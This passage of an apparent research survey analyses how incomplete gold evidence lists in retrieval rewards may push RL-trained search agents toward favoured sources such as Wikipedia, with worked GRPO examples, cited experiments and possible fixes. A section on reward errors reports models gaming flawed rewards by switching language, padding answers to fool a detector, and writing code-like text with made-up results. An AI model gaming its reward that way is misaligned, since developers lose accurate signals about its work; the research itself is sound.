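reward = 0.4 × correctness + 0.2 × usefulness of operators + 0.4 × word overlap

A language model judges whether the answer agrees with the reference and whether the operators helped. If the total is zero, the agent still gets 0.1 for using any operator.

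In the minimum-wage example, this reward works only if the label is current. Suppose the label is still $14. An agent that uses a date filter, finds the 2025 page and answers $16 gets 0.2 if the judge considers the filter useful and 0.1 otherwise. An agent that runs a plain search, finds the 2021 article and answers $14 gets 0.8. Training would therefore discourage the search recommended in the example. If the label were updated to $16, the first agent would get up to 1.0 and the second would get nothing.

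Training raised the share of searches that used operators from 10% to 75%, counting all operators, not just date filters. On four test sets, WebFilter was 0.4 to 1.2 points more accurate than the agent from Zheng and colleagues. These sets have fixed reference answers from older collections, so the scores can't show whether the agent became better at finding current facts. A date filter is also only a rough guide, because a new page can repeat an old figure, and the best source for a law that hasn't changed can be an old page.

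## How missing labels teach an agent to favour some sources

A gold list that leaves out half of all valid pages may only slow an agent's training if the missing pages are spread evenly across sources. If most of them come from a few sources, the list may change which sources the agent uses.

### When mistakes are random

Suppose a program gives 1 point for each page it recognises as evidence and 0 for any other page. Its false positive rate is the share of invalid pages that get the point, and its false negative rate is the share of valid pages that don't. In the simplest error model, the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the page is valid. An invalid page then earns the false positive rate on average, and a valid page earns 1 minus the false negative rate. The difference between these averages is

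J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect list. If the list misses 50% of valid pages and the program credits 5% of invalid ones, a valid page receives an average reward of 0.50 and an invalid page 0.05. J is the difference, 0.45, so the reward still pushes the agent towards valid pages, but less than half as strongly as with a perfect list. At J = 0, valid and invalid pages receive the same average reward, and below 0, invalid pages receive more.

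In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse how such errors affect GRPO training. In their mathematical model, wrong answers disappear whenever J is positive, and the errors affect only how long this takes. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting its rewards. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as the mathematical model predicts.

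*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards, most of them for mathematics, and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which lowered J to 0.2. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. But another model in the same study collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if training stops after a fixed number of steps, or if a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

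All this assumes that the errors are random, meaning that they are unrelated to anything about an attempt except whether it is correct. An error is systematic if it also depends on some other feature of the attempt, such as the source the agent chose. An agent can learn to avoid systematic errors but not random ones. A list built from Wikipedia causes systematic errors because it omits some valid Wikipedia pages and nearly every valid page on other sites.

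### One question, four correct answers

The three calculations that follow are illustrations with simplified or invented numbers, not measurements.

In the first, an agent makes four attempts at the Temple question and answers correctly each time. It reads W1 in all four attempts, W2 in two and O2 in the other two. With an outcome reward, each attempt earns 1, so every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training.

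With a bonus of 0.25 × coverage, the W2 attempts score 1.25 and the O2 attempts score 1.125. The mean is 1.1875 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.072, so the advantages are about +0.87 and −0.87. Because of the missing label, a question that would have produced no update now produces a full-sized update against the State Department's page.

A smaller bonus would not help here, because dividing by the standard deviation brings the advantages back to the same size.

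The missing label matters much less when some of the answers are wrong. Suppose one attempt reads W2 and another reads O2, and both answer correctly, while the other two find nothing and answer incorrectly. The rewards are 1.25, 1.125, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about +0.95, +0.77, −0.86 and −0.86. Training then reinforces the O2 attempt almost as strongly as the W2 attempt. The problem should therefore grow as the agent improves and more of its attempts answer correctly.

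Ties are common in practice. Huang and colleagues found tied answer scores in 332 of 768 saved groups of five attempts. Adding dependency coverage to the reward would have produced an update in 63 of the tied groups at every weight they tried from 0.05 to 1. In 35 of the 63, all five answers had scored zero, which is the case the bonus is meant for. In the other 28, the attempts had tied on a higher score, so the bonus alone would have determined which ones were reinforced. Favouring an attempt that found evidence over one that guessed may often have been right, but the counts don't show how often the bonus would have favoured a listed page over an equally good unlisted one.

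When Huang and colleagues credit coverage to individual queries instead, training affects the choice of source more directly. In the group of four correct answers, the final answers get an advantage of zero, while the queries that found O2 get −0.43 or lower. This credit also applies in groups where the answers differ, so a wrong answer elsewhere in the group doesn't outweigh it.

### A less reliable source can win

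One update against O2 would hardly matter if the next question produced an update in its favour. Over many questions, the net direction of the updates depends on how often each source is valid and how often the list includes it.

Let v be the probability that a page from a source is valid, and let l be the source's listing rate, the probability that a valid page from it is on the gold list. If the program never credits an invalid page, pages from that source receive an average retrieval reward of v × l. The most reliable source therefore has the highest average reward when all sources have the same listing rate, but a less reliable source can have a higher one when the rates differ.

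The second example compares Wikipedia with an official site. Each question requires one fact, and the agent answers correctly whenever the page it reads is valid.

| | Wikipedia | Official site |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the page is valid (v) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Listing rate (l) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Average answer score | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Average retrieval reward (v × l) | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Total with a retrieval weight of 0.25 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
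| Total with a retrieval weight of 0.50 | 1.160 | 1.045 |

The official site scores 0.15 higher on answers, and Wikipedia scores 0.53 higher on retrieval. Wikipedia therefore has the higher total score once the retrieval weight exceeds 0.15 / 0.53, or about 0.28. Huang and colleagues chose a weight of 0.25, just below this threshold. Han and colleagues weight answer and recall equally, which corresponds to a weight of 1, far above it. If each question needs two facts and the sources are alternatives for only one, the retrieval gap is halved and the threshold rises to about 0.57.

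J does not reveal this reversal. If the agent reads both sources equally often, the list misses 48% of the valid pages the agent reads, so J is 0.52. At that value, the random error model would predict slower learning in the right direction. If the agent then switches entirely to Wikipedia, the share of missed pages falls to 10% and J rises to 0.90. The reward has become more accurate as measured by J, but the agent's accuracy has fallen from 87.5% to 80%.

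The threshold of 0.28 applies when training subtracts the group's mean from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO works this way, according to Gupta and Joshi. Dr. GRPO would also reduce the advantages in the first illustration from 0.87 to about 0.06.

With standard GRPO, the threshold can disappear, so that the less reliable source gains at any positive weight. Suppose half of the attempts at each question read Wikipedia and half read the official site, and attempts that read the same page get the same score. GRPO then makes the same size of update for any gap in score, so the overall effect depends on how often each source scores higher. If validity and listing are independent for the two sources, Wikipedia scores higher on about 59% of questions and the official site on about 21%, and they tie on the rest. In most of the questions where Wikipedia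 scores higher, both pages are valid but only the Wikipedia page is on the list.

In real groups, attempts also fail for reasons unrelated to their source. These failures increase the standard deviation and reduce the updates from small gaps, as in the mixed group above. Real training would therefore probably fall between the two calculations.

### How far the shift goes

Many training procedures subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs, and multiply it by a weight, β. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the choice probabilities that maximise average reward minus this penalty:

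final share ∝ starting share × e^(reward / β)

For the third illustration, suppose that an agent initially uses W2 and O2 equally often, that W2 earns 0.125 more, and that β is 0.05. The formula multiplies the odds of choosing W2 by e^(0.125 / 0.05), or about 12, which moves the split from 50:50 to 92:8.

A convenient way to describe such a split is the effective number of sources:

effective number = e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p

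Here p is each source's share, and H is the entropy of the shares. The result is the number of equally used sources that would have the same entropy. Two equally used sources give 2, and a single source gives 1. At 92:8 the effective number is 1.3, which is closer to using one source than to using two equally.

The result depends heavily on the penalty:

| Penalty weight β | Share of W2 : O2 | Effective number of sources |
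|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56 : 44 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 78 : 22 | 1.70 |
| 0.05 | 92 : 8 | 1.31 |
| 0.01 | nearly 100 : 0 | 1.00 |

The effect also depends on the reward formula. The F1 reward that Gandhi and colleagues use penalizes the agent for unlisted pages, so it separates the W2 and O2 attempts by 0.35. With β at 0.05, that gap would reduce O2's share to less than 0.1%.

The final shares also depend on the starting shares. An agent that begins by choosing O2 90% of the time would end up choosing it about 42% of the time, not 8%, because the penalty keeps pulling it back towards its starting shares.

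Two papers draw opposite conclusions from this kind of formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that no option the starting model uses can disappear completely, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same type of distribution for competing problem-solving strategies and concludes that the penalty does not prevent collapse. The mathematics in both is correct, but a source's share can stay above zero and still be far too small to matter to readers of the agent's answers.

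The formula describes where ideal training on unscaled rewards would end. Huang and colleagues use a penalty weight of only 0.001, but GRPO rescales their rewards and they stop training after a limited number of updates, so the formula can't predict the mix of sources in their agent.

### When a reward rejects one form of correct answer

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of systematic errors in actual training. The models had to add and subtract several decimal numbers, so the researchers could check every answer exactly and introduce only the errors they wanted. They trained two models for up to 500 steps with a refinement of GRPO, using four attempts at each question.

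In one version, the reward rejected correct answers if the response contained a common formatting mark for setting off an equation. In another, it rejected correct answers if the mark was absent. The table shows how many answers to new questions were correct after training:

| Error in the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
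| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |

When the reward rejected answers with the mark, both models first learned to leave it out. After that, nearly all their correct answers earned the reward, and they caught up with the models trained on an accurate reward. OLMo was much more accurate under this systematic error than when the reward rejected a random half of its correct answers, because it could change its behaviour to get around the systematic error.

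A more extreme reward rejected every answer written in English, which at first included almost all of the correct ones. Qwen soon began to earn points by answering in Chinese, and OLMo by inserting repetitive words into its English answers, which made the language detector misclassify them. Accuracy then improved, but after a longer delay than with the less extreme reward.

An agent trained with an incomplete gold list could respond in much the same way. If it switches from O2 to W2, its reward for the answer does not fall and its reward for retrieval rises. A developer who tracks accuracy and average reward would see both hold steady or rise, and could not tell from them that the agent had stopped using a good source.

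The comparison is imperfect because Egashira and colleagues gave a rejected answer no points, while an attempt that reads O2 usually loses only a bonus. Unlike answer formats, sources are also not interchangeable, so an agent that has learned to avoid official sites will do worse on questions that only those sites can answer. Egashira and colleagues note that if a reward rejects everything from one domain, the model gets no useful signal there and stops improving. A search agent would still have the outcome reward to learn from in that case.

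Accuracy does not always recover. OLMo finished almost 9 points lower when the reward rejected answers without the mark. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which the errors came from an ordinary answer checker, not from the researchers. Its model reached 51.82%, compared with 54.46% when the researchers corrected the wrongful rejections. Such errors are also likely to be systematic, so *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of answer checkers for mathematics, sorts the checkers' mistakes by the form of the answer.

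False positives did far more damage than false negatives in the arithmetic experiments. When the reward also accepted any response containing the word "python", Qwen learned to write code-like text with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. An incomplete list mainly causes false negatives, so it is more likely to change which sources the agent favours than to cause a similar collapse. A retrieval reward that credits any page containing the answer string carries a greater risk of collapse.

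### Other reasons an agent may narrow its sources

Training may lead an agent to use fewer sources even if its gold list is complete. In the mathematical model that Rad and colleagues analyse, GRPO gradually concentrates on one correct approach, although all correct approaches earn the same reward. An approach's share of the correct attempts grows if it is larger than the sum of the squares of all the shares. If two equally good sources have shares of 60% and 40%, the sum is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the larger share grows and the smaller one shrinks until the first source dominates.

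This happens because training reinforces an approach more often when the model uses it more often. The effect depends on the training method. Rad and colleagues also give a formula for updates that use KL divergence to limit each step, under which the model keeps using two equally rewarded approaches in the same ratio.

Other work suggests that similar pressure can arise without labelling errors. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes very simple language models trained with a reward that only checked whether an output was valid. With a weak penalty, 99.6% of the outputs were valid by the end of training, but the models had lost most of their variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the goal of maximising average reward and argues that a KL penalty only works against it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement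 Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* adds that, with a weak penalty and equal rewards, the distribution that training aims for already tends to be concentrated.

Ordinary narrowing favours the source the model used most at the start, while missing labels favour the source the list covers best. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could start with an agent that mostly uses official sites and train one copy with a Wikipedia-based list and another with outcomes alone. If only the first copy moves to Wikipedia, the list is the likely cause. The test wouldn't work with an agent that already prefers Wikipedia, because both explanations predict the same change.

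### What weakens the effect

An agent can learn to favour W2 over O2 only if it can reach both. If agents are trained on Wikipedia alone, missing labels can at most change which Wikipedia articles they favour.

The agent also needs some control over which source it reads. Training changes only the text the model writes, such as its queries and its choices of which results to open, so an agent could learn to put "Wikipedia" in its queries or to open familiar sites first. But if one query returns W2 and O2 together, the agent gets credit for W2 whichever page it relies on. *SEEDS* gives the agent more control because it rewards decisions about which documents to open.

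The agent's preference also changes only if attempts at the same question differ. If all four attempts read O2, they all earn 1.125 and the preference stays the same. An agent with a strong habit of using official sites may therefore keep it, because it rarely produces the W2 attempt that would score higher. More random sampling would make such differences more common.

A large accuracy advantage can outweigh a low listing rate, at least when the retrieval weight is small and training doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The effect also shrinks if the list covers sources more evenly, even if it still misses many pages.

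*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that models learn to exploit such errors at all. Zhang trained small programming models with tests that accepted some wrong programs because of real weaknesses in a widely used test set. A given wrong program passed every time. A model trained with these tests earned 8.37 points more reward than a copy trained with stricter tests, but its pass rate on new problems was only 0.20 points lower. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow from its level at the start of training. Zhang suggests that the tests rewarded mistakes the model already made, and that it did not learn to make more of them.

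That result may not carry over to sources. The weaknesses differed from one programming task to the next, and the largest group of wrongly accepted programs contained 55 different programs, so no single habit would have been rewarded across tasks. If the gold evidence list comes from Wikipedia, however, choosing Wikipedia is rewarded on thousands of questions. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that models can learn this kind of shortcut when their training data more often pairs one source with the better item, although it used a different training method. Zhang's experiment also concerned false positives, in models of at most 1.5 billion parameters trained mostly for 400 steps, so it doesn't show what would happen with longer training or larger models.

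Nobody seems to have tested directly whether missing labels teach a search agent to favour some sources. Gupta and Joshi searched for work published up to September 2026 and found no training studies of reward errors in tasks where a model acts over many steps. The evidence for such tasks came from audits of the reward programs. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Researchers, including Huang and colleagues, have trained search agents with retrieval rewards, but they have not varied how often evidence from different sources is listed to see whether the agent's choices change accordingly.

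A developer can't tell from training logs alone whether a page that scored zero was useful. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that when a reward accepts some wrong responses, the training record can't be used to identify them, because it would look the same if those responses were right. Their proof assumes that the reward never rejects a correct response, but the same reasoning applies when a reward does reject correct responses. The retrieval reward records a zero both for O2 and for a useless page, and the answer score offers only a hint, because an agent can also answer correctly from memory.

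## What experiments and audits show about source preference and diversity

The calculations in the previous section predict that training with an uneven gold list could lead a search agent to favour some sources. That can happen only if language models form preferences for sources and training can change those preferences. Experiments now provide good evidence for both, but none of them used agents trained with gold lists.

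### Equally good items from different sources

Song and colleagues studied how 12 models choose among real search results, using 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scientific papers. They gave each model a search tool that returned up to ten results, each with a title, a short excerpt and a web address. The model couldn't open the pages, but it could search again or select any number of results as matching the request.

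A model may select one site's items more often only because they are better or because the search engine lists them first. To control for quality, the researchers had a separate language model judge which of the user's requirements each item met, such as "machine washable" or "under $50", without seeing the source. They compared two items only if both met exactly the same requirements. To control for position, they showed each list in every rotation, so that each item appeared once in each position, and compared how the model treated the two items when each was in the same position.

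From these comparisons they estimated a rating β for each source, with the average source at 0, and turned it into a preference score:

preference score = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2))

The score estimates how much more often the model would select an item from this source than a comparable item from an average source. The term with ν accounts for ties, in which the model selects both items or neither. If β is 0.5 and ν is 2, for example, the score is about 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

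All 12 models preferred some sources and avoided others in all three domains. Of the 144 pairings of a model with one of the four most frequent sources in each domain, 110 showed a statistically significant preference. The median score was +15 points for preferred sources and −18 for avoided ones. All 12 models preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia.

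Such preferences were much less common among rarer sources. Across all sources with enough data for a rating, about 85% of combinations were neutral, although many of these may have had too few comparisons to detect a preference.

Song and colleagues also compared pairs of items in which the better one met every requirement the worse one met, plus one more. When the model selected exactly one of the two, it chose the worse item a median of 68% of the time if that item came from a preferred source and the better one from an avoided source. The figure was 2% when the sources were swapped and 19% when both were neutral. The labels "preferred" and "avoided" came from the same runs, which may exaggerate the gap a little.

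Some of these choices were probably sensible. The six shopping sources the models mostly avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Yahoo and Instagram, none of which is mainly a shop. A video about a jacket can cover every feature the user asked for and still be a poor answer for someone who wants to buy a jacket. Matching items on their stated requirements doesn't remove this difference.

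### Hiding and swapping the source

To test whether a source's name itself affects the models' preferences, Song and colleagues showed 11 of the models the same search results with the web addresses and site names hidden. Restoring the addresses and names raised the average score of preferred sources by 5.8 points and lowered that of avoided sources by 5.9. In nine of the models, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of the change. Any preference that remained when both were hidden must have come from something else, such as the wording of the excerpts.

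They then asked each model to choose between two items that met the same requirements, and swapped the items' web addresses while leaving the titles and excerpts unchanged. In every domain, all 12 models chose an item more often when it carried the address of a preferred source. The difference ranged from 19 to 65 points for products, 2.5 to 24 for hotels and 9 to 21 for scientific papers. The figures for papers are probably the best guide to how a research agent would behave.

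*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reached similar conclusions from tests in which the competing items had essentially the same content. It also reports that source preferences sometimes override the content completely and vary with the model and the setting, and that simple instructions often fail to remove them.

Missing information seems to strengthen source preference. In one case, the user wanted a *Star Wars* shirt for under $50, and neither the eBay nor the Walmart excerpt gave a price. The agent chose Walmart on the assumption that Walmart would be cheap. When Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to both items in such pairs, the five models they tested chose the preferred source less often, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that the web address was unrelated to the price made almost no difference.

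A search agent is often in the same position, because it has to use short previews to decide which results to open. If neither preview mentions Shirley Temple's protocol post, the agent has to guess whether Wikipedia's W2 or the State Department's O2 is more likely to contain it. A learned habit could have the most influence on guesses like this.

### Where existing preferences may come from

These preferences can arise without a faulty gold list. Among the 20 most frequent sources for each model, those whose items met more of the users' requirements on average also tended to have higher preference scores. The correlation was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers. A model could have learned this pattern from the web pages in its pretraining or from later training on people's choices, and applied it even when two items were equally good.

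The models also largely agreed, although they came from several companies. For 10 of the 12 most frequent sources, no model preferred the source while another avoided it. This suggests a shared cause, such as similar web data or real differences between the sites, and makes one developer's reward a less likely explanation. Differences in instructions can't explain the results, since all the models received the same prompt.

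A search agent's preference for Wikipedia is not by itself evidence that the agent learned it from its gold list. The agent may have had the preference before training, and favouring Wikipedia may often be right. Evidence of the list's effect would be a change in the preference after training with the list.

### Training a preference for an invented source

Song and colleagues showed that training can create a source preference. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which takes two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and trains the model to make the better one more probable relative to the other. Each prompt contained a shopping request and two products, and each response selected one of the products. The better product always met exactly one more requirement than the other.

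The researchers replaced the products' real sources with invented ones, such as "Kelto" and "Varnis". In one version of the training data, the better product came from Kelto in 50% of the 5,000 pairs. In the other versions, that share was 80% or 20%. They trained three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters and tested them on new requests with two products that met the same requirements. Each product appeared under both names and in both positions, so a model that ignored the source would have chosen each name half the time.

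They used two more pairs of invented names, and then repeated the experiment with Amazon against eBay, Etsy and AliExpress. The ranges cover the different models and, for Amazon, the different competitors:

| How often the source had the better product in training | Invented source chosen | Amazon chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | about 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| 50% | about 50% | 49.7–51.9% |
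| 80% | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

The labels depended only on the products, and nobody told the models that Kelto was a better shop, but they still learned to favour the name that usually appeared with the better product. The Amazon results also show that a few thousand examples can remove or reverse an existing preference. A gold list that covers all sources equally well would be the nearest equivalent to the 50% version.

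This experiment is the closest causal evidence for what an uneven gold list might do, but it differs from search-agent training in important ways. The models chose between two shopping items and did no searching. They learned from a fixed set of pairs, whereas an agent in reinforcement learning can learn only about sources that turn up in its own attempts. The product labeled as better also really was better, while an incomplete gold list gives W2 more credit than O2 even though both support the fact equally well.

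It's unclear whether these differences make the effect of a gold list stronger or weaker. When one product really is better, a model can learn to recognise quality and ignore the source. But when two pages are equally good and only one earns a bonus, often only the source can predict which one, so the model may learn to rely on the source more easily. On the other hand, an agent that reads O2 usually still earns the larger reward for a correct answer, and Song and colleagues' models received no such second reward.

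A link as strong as the one in the 80% condition is at least plausible. In the previous section's invented example, the listing rates are 90% for Wikipedia and 20% for an official site. At those rates, when both pages are valid but only one is listed, the listed page is Wikipedia's about 97% of the time.

### What research agents read and use

Audits of working research agents are more realistic than these experiments, but they are much worse at separating causes. For example, the effect of search result order can look like a source preference. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect with 200 questions from systematic reviews. Each question had a fixed set of candidate studies, each scored from −1 to 1 for the direction and strength of its evidence. Two models searched the same set twice, once with the supporting studies ranked first and once with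 the opposing studies first. The average score of the studies they read differed by 0.24 between the two orders.

The models and the available studies were the same, so the ranking caused the difference. The experiment measured which way the evidence pointed, not who published it, but ranking could also affect which publishers an agent uses. If a search engine usually puts Wikipedia first, an agent that opens the top result will appear to prefer Wikipedia even if it ignores who published the page.

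How many pages repeat a piece of evidence may also affect whether agents use it. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined six research agents, including those of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, on 100 questions chosen because they tend to produce errors. They grouped retrieved passages with similar meaning and counted a group as used if at least one of its passages supported something the agent wrote. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups, the agents ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones. Each of the six agents ignored a larger share of the small groups, and Zhan and colleagues conclude that agents prefer evidence that many pages repeat.

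If so, agents would tend to overlook a page like O2, which shares little wording with other pages about Temple, in favour of an article with many copies. But the counting method could produce this gap by itself, because a larger group has more passages and so more chances to count as used. For example, an agent that used each passage with a probability of 3%, regardless of content, would ignore about 86% of groups with five passages and 74% of groups with ten. These group sizes are invented, but they show that a gap of about ten points is weak evidence for a preference.

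Zhan and colleagues also found that agents used far more of what they retrieved early than of what they retrieved later, even when the later results were more relevant. An agent may be relying too heavily on its first findings, or may already have most of what it needs. In either case, the source the search engine returns first has an advantage.

### How much citations change between runs

An agent with a strong preference for particular pages should cite many of the same ones each time it gets the same question. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's Deep Research the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of shared links by the number of distinct links in the two reports combined. The median was just over 0.01. A typical report had 79 links, so two reports typically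 shared only one or two.

Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, found that two other agents differed greatly in how much their sources varied. Each agent compared Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses 18 times, with small changes to the prompt. The agent built on an OpenAI model cited 21 different pages in all, and 94% of its citations were to nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings. On average, the sources cited in two of its reports overlapped by 44%. The agent built on an Anthropic model cited 391 different pages, with an average overlap of 5%.

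Much of that contrast comes from the length of the citation lists. The OpenAI agent cited about 7 pages per report, so its 44% overlap means roughly four shared pages. The Anthropic agent cited about 35, so its 5% overlap means roughly three. The OpenAI agent also opened official documents, while the Anthropic agent wrote its reports from search results alone. Because of these differences, Sharma and Suchdev don't attribute the contrast to the models. The more varied list also isn't necessarily better, because company filings are a good source for a company's revenue.

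Neither study measures preference for publishers, since two reports could cite different Wikipedia articles and have an overlap of zero. Pykälä and Kaski tested only one prompt on one system, and they couldn't tell whether the search tool returned different pages each time or the model chose differently among the same pages.

### Which websites AI search products cite

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, did count websites. In March 2026 they put the same set of questions to ten AI search products, half of the questions roughly in Chinese and half in English. The questions covered product recommendations, technical documentation, news and opinions. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites. For six of the products, the paper gives the share of the most-cited site:

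| Product | Most-cited site | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | Baijiahao | 20.0% |
| Doubao | Toutiao | 13.6% |
| Qwen | Baidu | 10.1% |
| Perplexity | YouTube | 3.7% |
| ChatGPT | Wikipedia | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek | Taobao/Tmall | 3.1% |

The 20 most-cited sites received 70.8% of Wenxin's citations but only 20.5% of DeepSeek's. The products also favoured different sites. The average overlap between two products' top-20 lists was 0.201, or about seven shared sites.

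Wikipedia's 3.2% share shows that ChatGPT did not rely heavily on Wikipedia for these questions, but it is weak evidence about the effect of gold lists. An encyclopedia is rarely the best place to find out which leggings last longer or what changed in the latest version of a program, and a set of factual questions like those in HotpotQA might give a much higher share. The figure also comes from a finished product, with no earlier version for comparison.

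Ownership seems to explain some of the concentration. Sites owned by Baidu made up 24.4% of the citations from its product Wenxin, 13.7 times those sites' share in the other products. The figures were 25.9% and 13.5 times for ByteDance's Doubao, and 14.2% and 6.3 times for Tencent's Yuanbao. Most likely, each company's search system covers its own sites best or ranks them higher, but the language model could also have learned to choose them. Liu and colleagues saw only the finished answers, so they couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

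*Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI search products strongly favoured independent media, such as reviews and news sites, over companies' own sites and social media, while Google's ordinary results were more balanced. Yet Reddit was the most-cited site for both Grok and Google's AI search when Liu and colleagues tested them in 2026. The two studies used different questions and product versions, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but they show how hard it is to generalise about source preference in AI search.

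### Before and after search training

No published study appears to have varied how complete a gold list is and then measured how diverse the trained agent's sources are. There also seem to be no published figures for how often an agent reads Wikipedia before and after search training. A few studies have measured something related.

*KARL* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning on 230 BrowseComp-Plus questions. After the same number of searches, the trained versions had retrieved more distinct documents on average, although the training did not reward variety. This suggests that search training does not always narrow what an agent finds. But the measure counts documents regardless of their source, so an agent that went from retrieving 30 Wikipedia articles to 50 would count as more diverse even if it had stopped using every other site.

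Other training methods can make searches more repetitive. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) tracks how many different queries an agent makes per question. The number fell during training with two methods, AutoRefine and ReSeek. It rose to more than six with the paper's own method, which trains the agent to recognise when it still lacks evidence. The training method therefore affects how varied an agent's queries are, but different queries can still lead to the same website.

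Han and colleagues came closest to testing the reward itself when they penalised documents outside the gold list. Their agent searched much less often and presumably saw fewer sources as a result. However, the agent searched only Wikipedia, the gold list was the same in both versions, and Han and colleagues did not record whether the documents it no longer retrieved were useless or valid alternatives.

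## Ways to credit evidence that is not on the list

Developers have five main ways to repair a reward that gives O2 no credit. They can add pages to the list, check for facts instead of documents, score evidence by how much it helps with the answer, stop rewarding retrieval, or adjust the reward for the list's known error rate. Most of these remove some false negatives but introduce other errors.

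### Adding pages to the list

Nobody can check a whole corpus, so extending a list starts with choosing candidates. A language model or a person then judges whether each candidate supports a needed fact. Li, Huang and Yu (2026), in *RIVO*, built evidence lists this way for 3,588 questions. They took the questions from OpenResearcher, a larger collection whose gold documents, in their view, may be incomplete and poorly checked. Their procedure had four steps:

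1. A language model splits the question into clues that each state one fact.
2. A search model retrieves the five documents that best match each clue, from about 15 million web pages and the BrowseComp-Plus corpus.
3. GPT-5 mini judges whether each document supports the clue, is merely related to it or is irrelevant, and picks out the shortest supporting passage.
4. Human annotators check these judgments and decide whether the evidence is enough to answer the question. If it isn't, they revise the clues and search again. They drop the question after five failed rounds.

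If the Temple question went through this procedure with O2 in the corpus, the clue about her government post could bring up both W2 and O2, and both would join the list. Copies and independent sources would then receive full credit. But dozens of good pages may support a popular fact, and the annotators see only five per clue in each round.

A later step in the same project could create new false negatives. To collect distractors, Li and colleagues split each question into simpler queries, took the ten best documents for each, and kept those they had not already accepted as evidence. They describe no further check of these documents. A valid page that ranked sixth for its clue could therefore become a distractor. Kochergin and Konovalov found much of the missing evidence in documents of this kind.

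Candidates can also come from the pages agents retrieve, as they did when Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues extended their lists. A developer could do the same during training by judging the unlisted pages from each batch of attempts and adding the valid ones. The list would then grow as the agent's searches improve, which is when a fixed list probably becomes least reliable. The cost need not be prohibitive, because many attempts retrieve the same pages and each page needs only one judgment per question. For a different labelling task, Li and colleagues paid about $1,800 for GPT-4.1's judgments, or about 6 cents for each of the 29,252 usable labels.

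Relabelling is a variant that takes less work, in which a language model rechecks only the documents already marked as negative. It matters most when rewards penalize the agent for opening negatives. Under the rewards and penalties in *SEEDS*, relabelling the play article as positive would change its contribution from −0.05 to +0.15 and raise the play attempt's total from 1.10 to 1.30, equal to the W2 attempt's. Relabelling doesn't help with pages that nobody collected.

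Nobody seems to have measured how much training with a longer evidence list improves a search agent. Li and colleagues trained a small add-on model that redirects an agent's searches. They rewarded it for correct answers and well-formed search hints but not for retrieving listed documents, so their results don't show how the list affects training.

### Checking for facts instead of documents

A reward doesn't need a document list if a program checks whether the retrieved text states the needed facts. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *EG-GRPO* to train agents on the live web. They generate questions with an automated pipeline that links facts into a chain, and they keep those facts as a list of claims. For the Temple question, the claims might be that Temple played Corliss Archer in the film and that she served as Chief of Protocol.

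After each attempt, a language model acts as the judge. It reads the claims and the retrieved text and finds the first passage that explicitly supports each claim. The search that returned the passage earns

search reward = newly supported claims / all claims

W1 or the play article can support the first claim, and W2 or O2 can support the second. The W2, O2 and play attempts therefore all reach a total of 1. A second source for the same claim adds no credit.

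Each search also gets partial credit for claims that later searches find. The training procedure compares each search's score with the scores of searches that other attempts made after finding the same claims. If there are too few of those, it uses searches made after finding the same number of claims, or, if there are still too few, all searches for that question. It then adds half of the resulting advantage to the usual advantage for the final answer.

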